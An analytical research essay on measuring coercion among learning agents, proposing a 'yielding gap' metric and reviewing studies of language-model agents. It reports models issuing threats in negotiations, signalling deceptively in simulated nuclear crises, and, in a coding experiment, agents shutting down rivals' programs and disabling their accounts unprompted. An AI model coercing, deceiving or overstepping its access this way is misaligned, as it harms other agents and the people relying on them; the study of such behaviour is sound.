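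Only the paper's abstract seems to be public. It doesn't include any numbers, a formula for the index, a list of the standard metrics, or an explanation of how the index establishes that a threat is credible. This is weak evidence, but the patch game shows that the basic claim is plausible.

### Scores that stay the same

Perolat and colleagues introduced four summary scores for their commons game because they thought no single number could describe a group with mixed interests. *Efficiency* is the agents' total reward per step. *Sustainability* is the average time at which they collect rewards, which is early if they strip the field. *Peace* is the average number of untagged agents. *Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

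$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_{i} R_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents and $R_i$ is agent $i$'s return. If all returns are equal, $E = 1$.

In the patch game, Weak takes if Strong has no penalty and learns to yield if Strong penalises every Take. The returns are 3 and 1 in both cases, so the differences add up to 4, the denominator is 16 and equality is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75.

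| Per round | No penalty, Weak takes | Penalty available, Weak yields |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total reward | 4 | 4 |
| Equality | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unpenalised agents | 2 | 2 |
| Weak's reward | 3 | 1 |
| Strong's reward | 1 | 3 |

Sustainability doesn't change either, since rewards arrive in every round. Equality stays the same because the formula ignores which agent gets which return. A threat can even raise equality. If yielding meant splitting the food 2:2, Weak would still yield to avoid getting 0. Equality would rise to 1, although Weak would have lost a unit because of the threat.

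Individual rewards differ, so the easiest remedy is to list returns separately for agents that can impose the penalty and agents that cannot. Perolat and colleagues did this for their single tagger when they plotted each agent's return against how widely it ranged.

Equality is also more informative when the agents would otherwise earn the same. Suppose twelve foragers earn 10 each, and then one of them, a Tyrant, makes each of the others give it 1. The total is still 120, but the Tyrant now earns 21 and the others 9 each, so equality falls from 1 to about 0.91. A Tyrant would have little effect on equality only if it gained little or if the rewards were already uneven.

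A fall in equality isn't enough to show that there is a Tyrant, however. When Perolat and colleagues gave all twelve agents the beam and divided the map into walled regions with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to defend a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. On one map with an especially productive region, the others never caught up. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), equality in a game of river cleaning and apple picking fell from 0.94 to 0.67 when two colluding agents had one secret tool, and to 0.79 when they had a different one.

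*Fairness over Equality* notes that agents with different roles or capabilities can earn different rewards from identical policies. A defector may even earn less than a cooperator whose role earns more. The paper therefore adjusts each agent's reward for the range it could have earned. This makes sense for comparing how cooperative agents are, but a similar correction would make the patch game look better under coercion. If each agent's worst payoff in the game counts as 0 and its best as 1, Weak scores 1 and Strong 0.2 when Weak takes, while Weak scores 0.6 and Strong 1 when Weak yields. Yielding therefore raises the equality between their scores from 0.67 to 0.88.

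### A yielding gap

A more direct approach is to measure how much the penalty changes the target's behaviour. The index below is only an illustration, not the one in the Tyrant paper. Let $y_{\text{on}}$ be the share of rounds in which Weak yields when Strong can penalise it, and $y_{\text{off}}$ the share when the experimenter has disabled the penalty. The *yielding gap* is

$$G = y_{\text{on}} - y_{\text{off}}.$$

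Besides the gap, measuring coercion requires the *enforcement rate*, the share of Takes that Strong penalises when the experimenter forces Weak to take. In the patch game, a Weak that learns with the penalty always yields and one that learns without it always takes, so the gap is 1. Exploration shrinks the gap. If Weak acts at random 10 per cent of the time, it yields in 95 per cent of rounds with the penalty and 5 per cent without it, so the gap is 0.9.

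| Situation | Yields with penalty available | Yields with penalty disabled | Gap | Enforcement rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak yields to a live threat | 100% | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| Strong penalises, but Weak keeps taking | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Weak yields to a stale threat | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Weak yields for an unrelated reason | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The gap measures whether the penalty has changed what Weak does, and the enforcement rate measures whether Strong would still impose it. As in the deviation tests, the experimenter should also record how often Strong penalises Yields.

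In a larger population, reporting the gap for each penaliser is better than averaging it over everyone. Twelve agents form 132 ordered pairs. If one Tyrant makes all eleven others yield, the gap is 1 for those eleven pairs and 0 for the other 121, so the average is only 0.08.

### Why the target has to learn again

In the table, $y_{\text{off}}$ refers to a Weak that learned without the penalty. If the experimenter instead freezes the policy of a Weak trained with the penalty and then disables the penalty, Weak keeps yielding, so $y_{\text{off}} = 1$ and the gap is 0. A new Weak trained without the penalty learns to take, so $y_{\text{off}} = 0$ and the gap is 1, although Strong's threat is the same in both tests.

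Letting the trained Weak relearn also works if it explores for long enough to try an unpenalised Take. If it plays Take in only 5 per cent of rounds, there is a 60 per cent chance that it won't play Take in the first ten rounds, and a 0.6 per cent chance that it won't in the first hundred.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, give similar advice about agents that learn to send messages. They recommend measuring how much communication helps by training the agents from scratch with and without it, rather than cutting it off after training. They worried about the opposite error, because a neural network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the missing messages contained nothing useful. Likewise, a forager that has always seen an armed rival might behave oddly when the beam disappears, which could produce a gap unrelated to the threat.

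Retraining every agent creates another problem because Strong changes too. Without its beam, a tagger may stop guarding its territory and compete for food elsewhere, so the other agents would be responding to more than the loss of the threat. An experimenter could avoid this by freezing Strong's policy and training new targets against each of two beams, the real one and a harmless one. Strong fires the harmless beam in the same situations and gives up the same time or reward, but a hit does nothing. In the patch game, a Weak that faces harmless penalties gets 3 from every Take, so the gap is again 1.

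Results also vary from one training run to the next. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* when they tested whether memory helps agents. They trained pairs of runs with the same random seed, environment and algorithm, then tested statistically whether the differences within pairs were reliably above zero. The same design would work for measuring the yielding gap.

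### Measures of causal influence

Researchers who study communication between agents already have measures of how one agent affects another. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare what an agent does with what it would have done if another agent had acted differently. For agent $k$'s influence on agent $j$ in situation $s$, they calculate

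$$c = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s)\;\big\|\;p(a_j \mid s)\,\big].$$

The first distribution gives the probabilities of $j$'s actions after $k$'s actual action $a_k$. The second averages those probabilities over all the actions $k$ could have taken, weighted by how likely each was. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. The average of $c$ over many rounds estimates the *mutual information* between the agents' actions, which is how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other.

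In the patch game, this measure gives the strange result that the target appears to influence the penaliser, but not the other way round. Suppose Weak plays Take in 5 per cent of rounds and Strong penalises exactly those Takes. Weak's choice completely determines Strong's, so Weak's influence on Strong averages 0.29 bits per round. Strong's influence on Weak's next choice is zero, because this Weak has no memory of earlier rounds and its policy is now fixed. If Weak stops exploring, both scores are zero.

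The measure varies single actions while holding the policies fixed, so it would detect Strong's influence on a Weak that remembered the last round and yielded only after a penalty. It misses Strong's influence on the memoryless Weak, which comes through a conditional policy that Weak learned about earlier. To capture that effect, an experimenter has to change whether Strong can penalise and let Weak learn again.

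Jaques and colleagues used influence mainly as a training reward, and it increased the group's total reward in both Harvest and a river-cleaning game, Cleanup. In one run of Cleanup, an influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, so a nearby agent could infer from the movement that there was an apple outside its own view. This influence was helpful, but the researchers acknowledge that influence can also be non-cooperative. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the same point about the reward, which counts an effect on others whether or not anyone benefits.

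Jaques and colleagues thought that influence through messages avoided this problem. A listener can ignore messages and learns only from the game's rewards, so it should respond only to messages that help it earn more. In 100 experimental conditions for both games, agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

A threat can pass the same test. Suppose Strong can send a message before Weak chooses, and after sending it reliably penalises Weak for taking. Weak gets 1 if it responds to the message and 0 if it ignores it, but would get 3 if Strong could not penalise it. Responding to the message helps Weak, even though Weak would be better off if Strong had no power to penalise it. Among threatened agents, those that responded most would earn most, so responding and earning would again be positively correlated.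 There is no particular reason to suspect threats in these experiments, but the correlation can't rule them out. To do that, the researchers would have to compare the listeners with agents that nobody could threaten.

Lowe and colleagues show why one should measure the sender and the receiver separately. In their experiment, two agents exchanged messages and then played a simple game whose payoffs changed every round. The messages contained information about the sender's next action. In games with two actions each, the agents scored about 0.20 on *speaker consistency*, which measures this information. The score was still about 0.20 when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. In 89 per cent of these games, changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver.

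The messages matched the senders' actions because the same network layers produced both. When the researchers used separate networks, speaker consistency fell to 0.03. Lowe and colleagues call a link between an agent's messages and its own behaviour or observations *positive signalling*, and their effect on the receiver *positive listening*. The enforcement rate resembles a measure of signalling because it describes only what Strong does, while the yielding gap resembles a measure of listening. Strong may penalise every Take without making Weak yield, so a high enforcement rate alone is not evidence of coercion.

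Other measures estimate influence over longer periods. Tessera and colleagues examined 37 cooperative scenarios in which agents share a reward. High returns often did not show how the agents coordinated, and memory was necessary for high returns in only 43 per cent of the scenarios. One of the team's measures, *directed action information*, estimates how much one agent's past reveals about another's current action beyond what the second agent's own past reveals. The researchers distinguish this from coupling between actions in the same step, which may reflect only a fixed convention.

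Directed information could help identify agents that respond to a penaliser while they are still adjusting to it. It is less useful once a threat has worked completely. If Weak yields in every round, its own past perfectly predicts its next action, so Strong's past adds no information.

### Harmless coordination and fair sanctions

An index that only counted yielding would flag many harmless populations as coercive. In *Stubborn* (2023), two agents had fully aligned incentives, and each agent's stubbornness correlated with how often the other yielded to it. The researchers also gave one agent more accurate information, hoping that the other would learn to yield to it for their shared benefit, but the other agent did not learn this. If it had, it would have yielded all the time without being coerced. The yielding gap handles such cases well because it excludes yielding that also occurs without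 a penalty.

A penalty can also determine which agent yields under a convention. Suppose two agents meet in a narrow passage. Without a beam, chance decides which one learns to step aside, so each does so in half of the training runs. If one agent gets a beam and the other then steps aside in every run, the gap is 0.5. The beam changed who yields, but the target may lose only a few steps. The experimenter should therefore also report the *payoff change*, which is the target's return after training with the penalty available minus its return after training without it. In the patch game this is $1 - 3 = -2$ units per round.

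The payoff change also helps identify fair sanctions. Suppose two agents share a commons where each gets 1 if both over-harvest and 2 if both hold back, but either can gain by over-harvesting alone. One agent holds back and reliably fines the other for over-harvesting, and the other learns to hold back too. The gap is 1 and the enforcement rate is 100 per cent, as in the patch game, but the target's payoff rises by 1. The gap correctly shows that the fine controls the target's behaviour, but not whether the fine is fair.

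An agent's payoff can rise even when it is being coerced. In Brown and MacKay's pricing model, maximal coercion left the slow firm slightly better off than competition did, but the fast firm kept nearly all of the gain. The experimenter should therefore also measure the penaliser's gain and record which agents it penalises. *Fairness over Equality* warns that agents trained to reduce differences in reward can have an incentive to punish cooperators just for earning more.

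Smith and colleagues found that threats among language-model agents usually came with other forms of pressure. Removing only the penalty can also help in such cases.

### Coercion that the gap misses

The yielding gap can be zero even though a penalty has changed the population, as can happen with a stale threat. Suppose Strong has stopped penalising, but the trained Weak still yields. If the experimenter compares this Weak with one trained without the penalty, the gap is 1 and the enforcement rate is 0, which correctly identifies a stale threat. But if the experimenter trains a new Weak for each condition, both learn to take, because Strong no longer penalises anyone. The gap is then 0, and the experimenter misses that the original Weak still gives up 2 units per round.

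The gap can also miss targets that avoid the penaliser. Suppose Weak visits a patch in all 100 rounds when Strong has no penalty, and takes the food every time. With the penalty, Weak learns to stay away. It visits only four times, while exploring, and takes the food each time. The gap is 0 if the experimenter counts only visits, because Weak never yields on a visit in either condition, but 0.96 if the experimenter counts every round in which Weak could have visited, because Weak gives up the patch in 96 per cent of rounds with the penalty.

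Perolat and colleagues' experiment with one tagger needs this second kind of count. An experimenter could count the apples that the other eleven agents take from the tagger's territory, then compare that number with the number taken there in populations without a working beam. The researchers trained a population without the beam on the same map, but its agents often used up their apples before an episode ended, so they might have stayed away from that area because it had no apples. The experimenter would have to compare the two populations when similar numbers of apples were available.

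Weak may also replace one resource with another. Suppose it can harvest either a rich patch or a poor one in each round. Without a penalty it always chooses the rich patch, and when Strong guards that patch it always chooses the poor one. Its overall rate of taking doesn't change, because it takes one patch per round in both cases, but the gap for the rich patch alone is 1. Lowe and colleagues similarly object to measures of listening that average over all situations. If a message makes an agent choose one action in some games and the opposite action in others, the average can hide the effect.

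When several agents penalise the same action, disabling one agent's penalty at a time can give a gap of 0 for each of them. Suppose two agents both penalise every Take, and each penalty removes 3 units from Weak. Taking gives Weak 3 when neither agent can penalise, 0 when one can, and −3 when both can. Yielding gives 1, so Weak yields unless the experimenter disables both penalties, and only that joint test gives a gap of 1. Twelve agents that each have a beam give 4,096 combinations of working and disabled beams, so an experimenter who suspects several agents of enforcing the same demand would have to choose which combinations to test.

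## Threats between language-model agents

A Q-learner learns about a threat by being penalised, often several times, and the agent penalising it has to continue long enough to learn that the penalties work. Agents built on language models can skip both steps. One agent can state its demand and what it will do if the other refuses, and the other can give in before it is penalised.

Agents that state threats in words can easily bluff, and their targets can reply with an argument or a compromise. A target's reply depends largely on dispositions it acquired before the game, from human writing and later training on how to behave. The game's payoffs do not change these dispositions unless someone trains the model on the game, as Tran and Yu did with their pricing models. An experimenter therefore cannot work out from a payoff table how large a penalty would make a language model yield.

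### A dispute over a meeting time

Smith and colleagues had two AI assistants negotiate a meeting time for two team leads. Each assistant saw only its own team lead's calendar, which had eight one-hour slots. Each side's preferred slot clashed with something in the other's calendar, and exactly one slot was free for both. The influencing assistant scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for any other free slot, and 0 for a booked slot or no meeting. When both assistants had instructions to negotiate fairly, 97 per cent of runs ended on a slot worth 0.5.

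In the coercion condition, the influencer had instructions to use coercive pressure and could not concede, suggest alternatives or argue about the merits. It could penalise the other side either by adding a review to the other team lead's permanent record or by reporting the other assistant for misconduct, which might lead to that assistant's suspension. The target received a notice each time.

The influencer got its preferred slot in 53.5 per cent of runs, compared with 2.7 per cent under fair negotiation. But 44.7 per cent of runs ended without a deal, so its average score rose only from 0.51 to 0.54. An influencer that can get 0.5 by compromising gains from holding out only if the target gives in more than half the time. The no-deal figure is probably too high, because the researchers mistakenly limited these runs to 8 messages instead of 12, and every run without a deal was cut off at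 that limit.

The averages also hide large differences between the three models that played the target.

| Target | Influencer's slot, fair negotiation | Influencer's slot, persuasion | Influencer's slot, coercion | No deal, coercion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 13% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 47% | 79% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8% | 62% | 73% | 26% |

Coercion earned the influencer only about 0.15 per run against Claude Sonnet 4.6, far less than a compromise would have, but roughly 0.75 to 0.8 against the other two.

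Some of this success may have come from stubbornness rather than threats. In the persuasion condition, the influencer was also told to hold out for its slot but could not penalise anyone, and Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini still gave it the slot in about half of the runs or more. The persuading influencers moved off their preferred slot in 19 to 38 per cent of runs, depending on the target, while the coercing ones almost never did. An influencer that never moved might therefore have done better than the persuading ones, even without penalties.

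The influencers' own behaviour also shows that stated threats cannot explain much of the Claude models' success. In the coercion condition, Claude Opus 4.6 stated a threat in only 17 of its more than 400 scheduling runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4. Yet against Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini, both scored 0.33 to 0.43 more than they did when negotiating fairly. Grok 4.20, which made threats in practically every run of the study's other coercion tests, scored 0.22 less than its fair-negotiation baseline against the same two targets. This doesn't rule out coercion, because the Claude models may have filed reviews or reports without announcing them.

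Smith and colleagues' design cannot separate the two explanations. Separating them would require a condition in which the influencer holds out just as firmly but its reviews and reports have no effect, as with the harmless beam described in the last section.

The penalties were also flawed as threats because the influencer could not withdraw a review. Once it had filed one, the target could no longer avoid that loss by yielding, and its only reason to yield was the prospect of another penalty. Runs in which the influencer penalised the target on two or more turns ended with scores 0.40 below the baseline. The repeated penalties may not have caused the lower scores, because an influencer is most likely to penalise again when the target has already refused.

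### Why targets refuse or comply

Smith and colleagues also tested settings in which one agent reviewed another's work. Coercion had smaller and less consistent effects there than persuasion or deception. When reviewers rejected the work after a threat, they named the coercion in 80 per cent of cases and wrote that it had no bearing on their assessment in 77 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both in almost every rejection, and in 13 per cent it added that approving under coercion would itself be a failure. GPT-5.4 mini named the coercion in 60 per cent of its rejections.

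Reviewers that approved the work after a threat never gave the threat as their reason. The researchers suggest that the reviewers may have found the accompanying arguments convincing, in which case the threat did not coerce them. They also suggest that the threat may have worked, and the arguments let the reviewers give in without appearing to back down, as people and governments sometimes do.

Approval rates somewhat support the first reading. Kimi K2.6 threatened the reviewer in 98 per cent of its runs and won approval in 18 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 won approval equally often but almost never made a threat. However, the models also differ in how well they argue, and a reviewer's message is poor evidence of what caused its decision. A better test would show reviewers the same arguments with and without the threat.

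### Signals and actions in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied a conflict in which both sides could do enormous damage, unlike the scheduling runs, where the influencer could penalise the target but the target could not retaliate. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended move (the signal) and then chose their actual move. Moves ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ranked them on a numerical scale that the models could not see, and counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points.

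| Model | Action matched signal | More aggressive than signal | Less aggressive than signal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Payne describes Claude as reliable when the stakes were low and deceptive when they were high. Its low-level actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but 60 to 70 per cent of its more extreme actions went beyond what it had signalled. Part of this pattern may come from sorting the turns by the action taken. If Claude signalled a nuclear threat and then did something mild, the turn counted as low-level, which kept most bluffs out of the extreme categories. To measure how credible Claude's threats were, we would need to sort the turns by signal and count how often it followed through.

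The signals announced the next move unconditionally, so they were not quite threats. Both sides moved at once, and according to Payne's description of the turn order, each saw the other's signal only on the following turn. A signal could therefore build or damage a reputation but could not affect the opponent's response to the move it announced. The models also wrote a separate conditional statement each turn, which is closer to a threat in the sense used here.

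Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred anyone. After 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to actual strikes, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. After the use of tactical nuclear weapons, the rate was even lower, at 14 or 18 per cent on Payne's two counts. When the models did de-escalate, they only became less aggressive, and no model ever chose any of the eight moves that involved a concession.

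The rules of the game explain at least some of this. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A leader who backed down while the other side pressed on lost territory immediately. Unlike Weak in the patch game, Payne's leaders often had nothing to gain by giving way. The 25 per cent figure should also be compared with how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary military moves, since some would have de-escalated anyway.

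GPT-5.2 is the clearest example of how past restraint and bluffing can make opponents underestimate an agent's willingness to escalate. It won none of its four open-ended games against the other models but six of eight games with a deadline. In the open-ended games, its opponents learned to expect restraint and escalated. On turn 18 of one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear-level move but carried out only a conventional one. Its opponent, Gemini, had noted the gap between its signals and its actions and predicted another conventional move, but on turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes.

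A deadline had the opposite effect in the patch game, where Strong has no reason to penalise in the last round. This is because Strong loses food by penalising, whereas Payne's leaders gained territory directly by escalating. But each of Payne's scenarios either always had a deadline or never had one, so it is hard to separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

### A coercion game about Greenland

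Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, start from a much simpler model, in which US efforts to acquire or control Greenland are a game between the United States and Denmark. The United States chooses whether to offer a partnership or apply pressure, and Denmark chooses at the same time whether to accept or resist. The payoffs are Adl and Williams's own estimates of strategic value.

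| US choice | Denmark's choice | US payoff | Denmark's payoff |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Offer partnership | Accept | 2 | 2 |
| Offer partnership | Resist | −1 | 3 |
| Apply pressure | Accept | 3 | 1 |
| Apply pressure | Resist | 0 | 0 |

The United States gets 1 unit more from pressure than from partnership, whatever Denmark does. Denmark's best reply to pressure is to accept, so in the only equilibrium without randomisation, the United States applies pressure and Denmark accepts.

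Denmark is in almost the same position as Weak. It gets 3 if it resists without pressure, 0 if it resists under pressure and 1 if it gives in. But Strong loses 0.5 by penalising, whereas the United States gains from applying pressure, so it will do so whether or not Denmark gives in. In the terms used earlier, the pressure is more like a hazard than a threat. It would be a real threat if the United States preferred to stop once Denmark gave in.

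Adl and Williams then had eight language models play about 3,600 games of a larger version with six roles, including Greenland and NATO. All eight models escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of US coercion. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9 per cent of games. The two-player game predicts a much easier success, but this result doesn't refute it, because the simulation had more players and more possible moves. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation nearly back to its usual level.

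### Agents that disabled one another's work

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an experiment in which three copies of the same model each had to rewrite one piece of server software in a different programming language. None had instructions to threaten or obstruct anyone, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

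The agents soon assumed the others were deliberately getting in their way. They shut down one another's programs, wrote scripts to keep doing so automatically, and disabled one another's accounts. Some conflicts ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. In others, the agents realized their instructions conflicted and agreed to a truce, often apologizing and asking a human to step in.

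Most of this was obstruction. An agent locked out of its account cannot continue, whatever it decides, so a lockout is force, like the beam that removes a player from the game in Gathering. As in that game, the agents also benefited from removing rivals whether or not the rivals changed their behaviour. Anthropic reports no case in which one agent told another to stop or face a penalty.

The automatic scripts are a harder case because they were conditional, acting whenever a rival's program appeared. A rival might learn that there was no point in trying again. But shutting down a program mostly cancels what the rival gained by starting it, so the rival loses some effort and little else. This is like a penalty of exactly 2 units in the patch game, which leaves Weak with 1 unit whether it takes or yields. An agent that also disabled the rival's account for trying would impose a real penalty.

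The agents that gave up are the best candidates for having been coerced. They may have stopped to avoid further sabotage, or because they decided that fighting over shared software was wrong or pointless. Anthropic describes them as refusing to escalate, which fits either explanation. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by secretly making further sabotage impossible, letting the agents that gave up discover this, and watching whether they went back to work.

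The outcomes depended heavily on the model. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 per cent of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and made peace. In several others, the agents held a contest over whose version of the software ran fastest, and the losers handed over control as agreed. The agent working in the language Rust pushed for criteria that looked neutral but probably favoured its own version. It got its way without a penalty, although the others might not have agreed if they had known its reasons.

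### Instructed threats and learned threats

Instructions shaped much of the agents' behavior in these experiments. Smith and colleagues told their influencers to use coercion and not to concede, so the results show how targets respond to coercive agents but are weak evidence of how often agents would choose coercion themselves. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to exert any influence in a quarter of its scheduling runs in the coercion condition. Payne did not order the models to make threats, but described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios urged the attacker to seize a fleeting opportunity. Each model kept its distinctive style when it switched sides, so the role descriptions cannot fully explain the models' behavior. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of what agents do unprompted, but it mainly shows obstruction.

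A language model has also read countless descriptions of threats, so it can copy the idea without first discovering by trial and error that threats can work. This makes threats much easier to produce, but a model can also copy them where they don't work. For example, influencers kept holding out against Claude Sonnet 4.6 even though they would have scored more than three times as much by accepting the compromise.

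They kept doing so partly because they could not learn between runs. An agent could react to earlier messages within a run, but its weights never changed, so every new run started with the same model. An influencer that learned from its scores would probably stop threatening Claude Sonnet 4.6 and continue threatening Gemma. Targets could not learn across runs either. Gemma could not learn whether refusing more often would have got it a compromise, nor could Claude Sonnet 4.6 learn whether the penalties were worth avoiding. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals worked like a commitment to hold out. These experiments therefore cannot show whether yielding would spread, fade or outlast the threat, as it can among Q-learners.

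The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected they were being tested. Smith and colleagues did not control for this and note that it could bias the results in either direction. A model might follow its safety training more carefully when it thinks someone is watching, or act with less restraint because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The exact rates of threatening and yielding outside the experiments are therefore uncertain.

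Letting the agents learn would address the larger gap. Experimenters could repeat the scheduling negotiation many times, train the influencer on its own scores without telling it to coerce anyone, and train the target on the consequences for its team lead. If the influencer began to use reviews and reports only against targets that gave in to them, and those targets stopped giving in once the penalties had no effect, this would be much stronger evidence of learned coercion than any threat the influencer was prompted to make.

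## Exploitation, concentrated power and what limits them

*Exploitation* here means getting another agent to cooperate on terms that leave it earning less than it would by learning on its own. Weak is both coerced and exploited when it yields for 1 unit instead of taking 3. The slow firm in Brown and MacKay's pricing model is coerced but not exploited, because it earns slightly more than it would under ordinary competition. An agent can also exploit another through payments, without a threat.

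Power is *concentrated* when one agent, or a small group, holds most of the capacity to make the others worse off. An agent can hold this capacity without using it. For example, Strong still dominates Weak even if it never penalises. A learned pecking order, as in Chicken Coop, is a different kind of inequality because every agent there has the same two moves.

### Exploitation by payment

*Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) studies agents that can send rewards to one another. The sender loses whatever it sends, and the recipient learns from its total reward. The agents use Learning to Incentivize Others, a 2020 method that calculates how a reward will change the recipient's next policy update.

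Chelărescu measured exploitation as

$$e = \max(0,\; G_{\text{alone}} - G_{\text{paid}}),$$

where $G_{\text{alone}}$ is the return of an agent that learns independently and $G_{\text{paid}}$ is its return, including payments, when it learns from others' rewards.

The main test was Escape Room, a small game in which one of two agents can leave through a door only while the other holds a lever. An agent loses 1 unit of reward for holding the lever or for walking to a closed door. In Chelărescu's version, going through the open door earned 1.1, and independent learners stayed where they started and got 0.

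When the agents could pay each other, one paid the other to pull the lever and then stopped paying. The second agent kept pulling at a loss, while the first collected the whole reward at the door. This resembles a stale threat, except that the second agent was still responding to payments that had ended.

When Chelărescu added an action that rejects incoming payments, the exploitation and the cooperation both stopped, and both agents went back to earning nothing. In the river-cleaning game Cleanup, one agent picked apples and paid its partner to clean. It ended up with −60 and its partner with +100, while independent learners got about 5 each. Whenever the paying agent tried to pay less, its partner stopped cleaning.

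The exploitation score depends heavily on how badly agents do when they learn independently. With the game's original prize of 10, independent learners both rushed to the closed door and lost 1 each. An unpaid lever-puller also loses 1, so its score would be zero even if its partner earned 10 from its work.

### How coercion could compound

The worry is that coercion might concentrate power by making further coercion easier. A penaliser would use the resources one target yields to increase its capacity to penalise, and so make more targets yield.

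The first two steps have reasonable evidence, at least in small games. The last step has support from theory, since the patch game and Brown and MacKay's model both show a stronger penaliser getting more. The third step is mostly conjecture, because in nearly all the experiments described so far, reward is only a score, which an agent cannot use to gain more power, such as a longer beam.

A variant of the patch game shows how much depends on that step. Suppose there are many patches, each with its own Weak, and Strong can guard only one at first. Guarding a patch brings Strong 2 extra units per round. If Strong can add a patch by giving up 10 units once, it has enough for the second after five rounds and for the third three rounds later. By the end of round 15, it guards ten. But if every guarded patch also needs 2 units of upkeep per round, Strong gains nothing from guarding and never expands.

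Expansion could also stop if targets leave, find another protector, or have little left to lose.

Hammond and colleagues expect that how easy coercion is outside games will depend on the balance between attack and defence. If AI systems get better at cyberattacks and defences don't keep up, extortion could become easier, more common and harder to detect. People could be targets too, for example through private information extracted by AI surveillance. Penalty power could plausibly grow this way, but this is a forecast, and it doesn't show that the proceeds of one threat would fund the next.

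### Learning to resist thieves

The Junior High Game does let players use power to gain more power. Kretchmer and Crandall used it in *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies* to study how agents learn to resist a hostile group. Ten players each start with a popularity of 100. In every round, a player can keep tokens to protect its own popularity, give them to others to raise those players' popularity, or attack with them to steal popularity. A popular player's tokens have more effect, so stealing popularity makes a player's later attacks stronger.

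Two of the ten players were scripted thieves called CATs. A CAT keeps all its tokens in the first round, which identifies it to the other CAT, and both then attack the weakest remaining player. Two CATs can dominate eight players that fail to coordinate. Against agents tuned to imitate human play, the CATs often defeated their victims one by one, and only about half of the CATs were eliminated.

Strength compounds in this game through force. CATs make no demands, and a victim cannot stop an attack by giving something up, so the game does not test whether coercion compounds. It supports the claim that stolen strength makes further theft easier, but it was designed to work that way.

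Kretchmer and Crandall started with agents whose behaviour depends on a few dozen numerical settings, which an evolutionary algorithm adjusts over 200 generations. They then tried three changes, including a "fear" score and chat. The score rises when another group is aggressive, large or fast-growing, or when others say they fear it. Chat let agents invite others into a group, announce attacks, make accusations, express fear and agree to proposals.

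The third change was to the training partners. Under *random* training, an agent's score came from games with randomly chosen members of the population. Under *homogeneous* training, all the learners in a game had the same settings, and under *mixed* training half of them did. Every training game also included two CATs. The results below are for agents without the fear score.

| Training partners | Final popularity, no chat | Final popularity, chat | CATs eliminated, no chat | Tokens kept, no chat |
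|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 81 | 85 | 96% | 81% |
| Mixed | 136 | 153 | 96% | 48% |
| Homogeneous | 149 | 181 | 93% | 44% |

Training partners had by far the largest effect on final popularity. Chat helped less, and fear alone made no significant difference. Agents trained with random partners eliminated thieves as well as those trained with similar peers, but they did it by hoarding most of their tokens, which left them poorer. Agents trained with similar peers could still spare tokens to help one another.

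Kretchmer and Crandall compare this to people learning shared norms among others like themselves. The way evolution scores the agents suggests a more specific reason. Attacking a thief uses up an agent's own tokens while everyone benefits, the second-order dilemma again. Under random training, an agent inclined to help attack thieves may be grouped with agents that aren't. When all the learners share its settings, an agent that helps also gets help, so its score reflects the value of acting together.

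The main weakness of this remedy is that rival companies would have little reason to train their agents as copies of one another. Agents trained this way may also do less well among strangers. In games with five of the human-like agents, homogeneously trained agents without chat averaged 200, compared with 321 for the human-like ones, though chat nearly closed the gap.

The averages were so far apart partly because, in some games, several human-like agents grew strong and then wiped out the others. Kretchmer and Crandall found such agents extremely difficult to stop and concluded that the best defence is to keep them from becoming strong. The fear score was meant to help with this, but the agents never learned to use it that way. Their training games included CATs, which attack from the second round, but no agents that grew strong first and attacked later.

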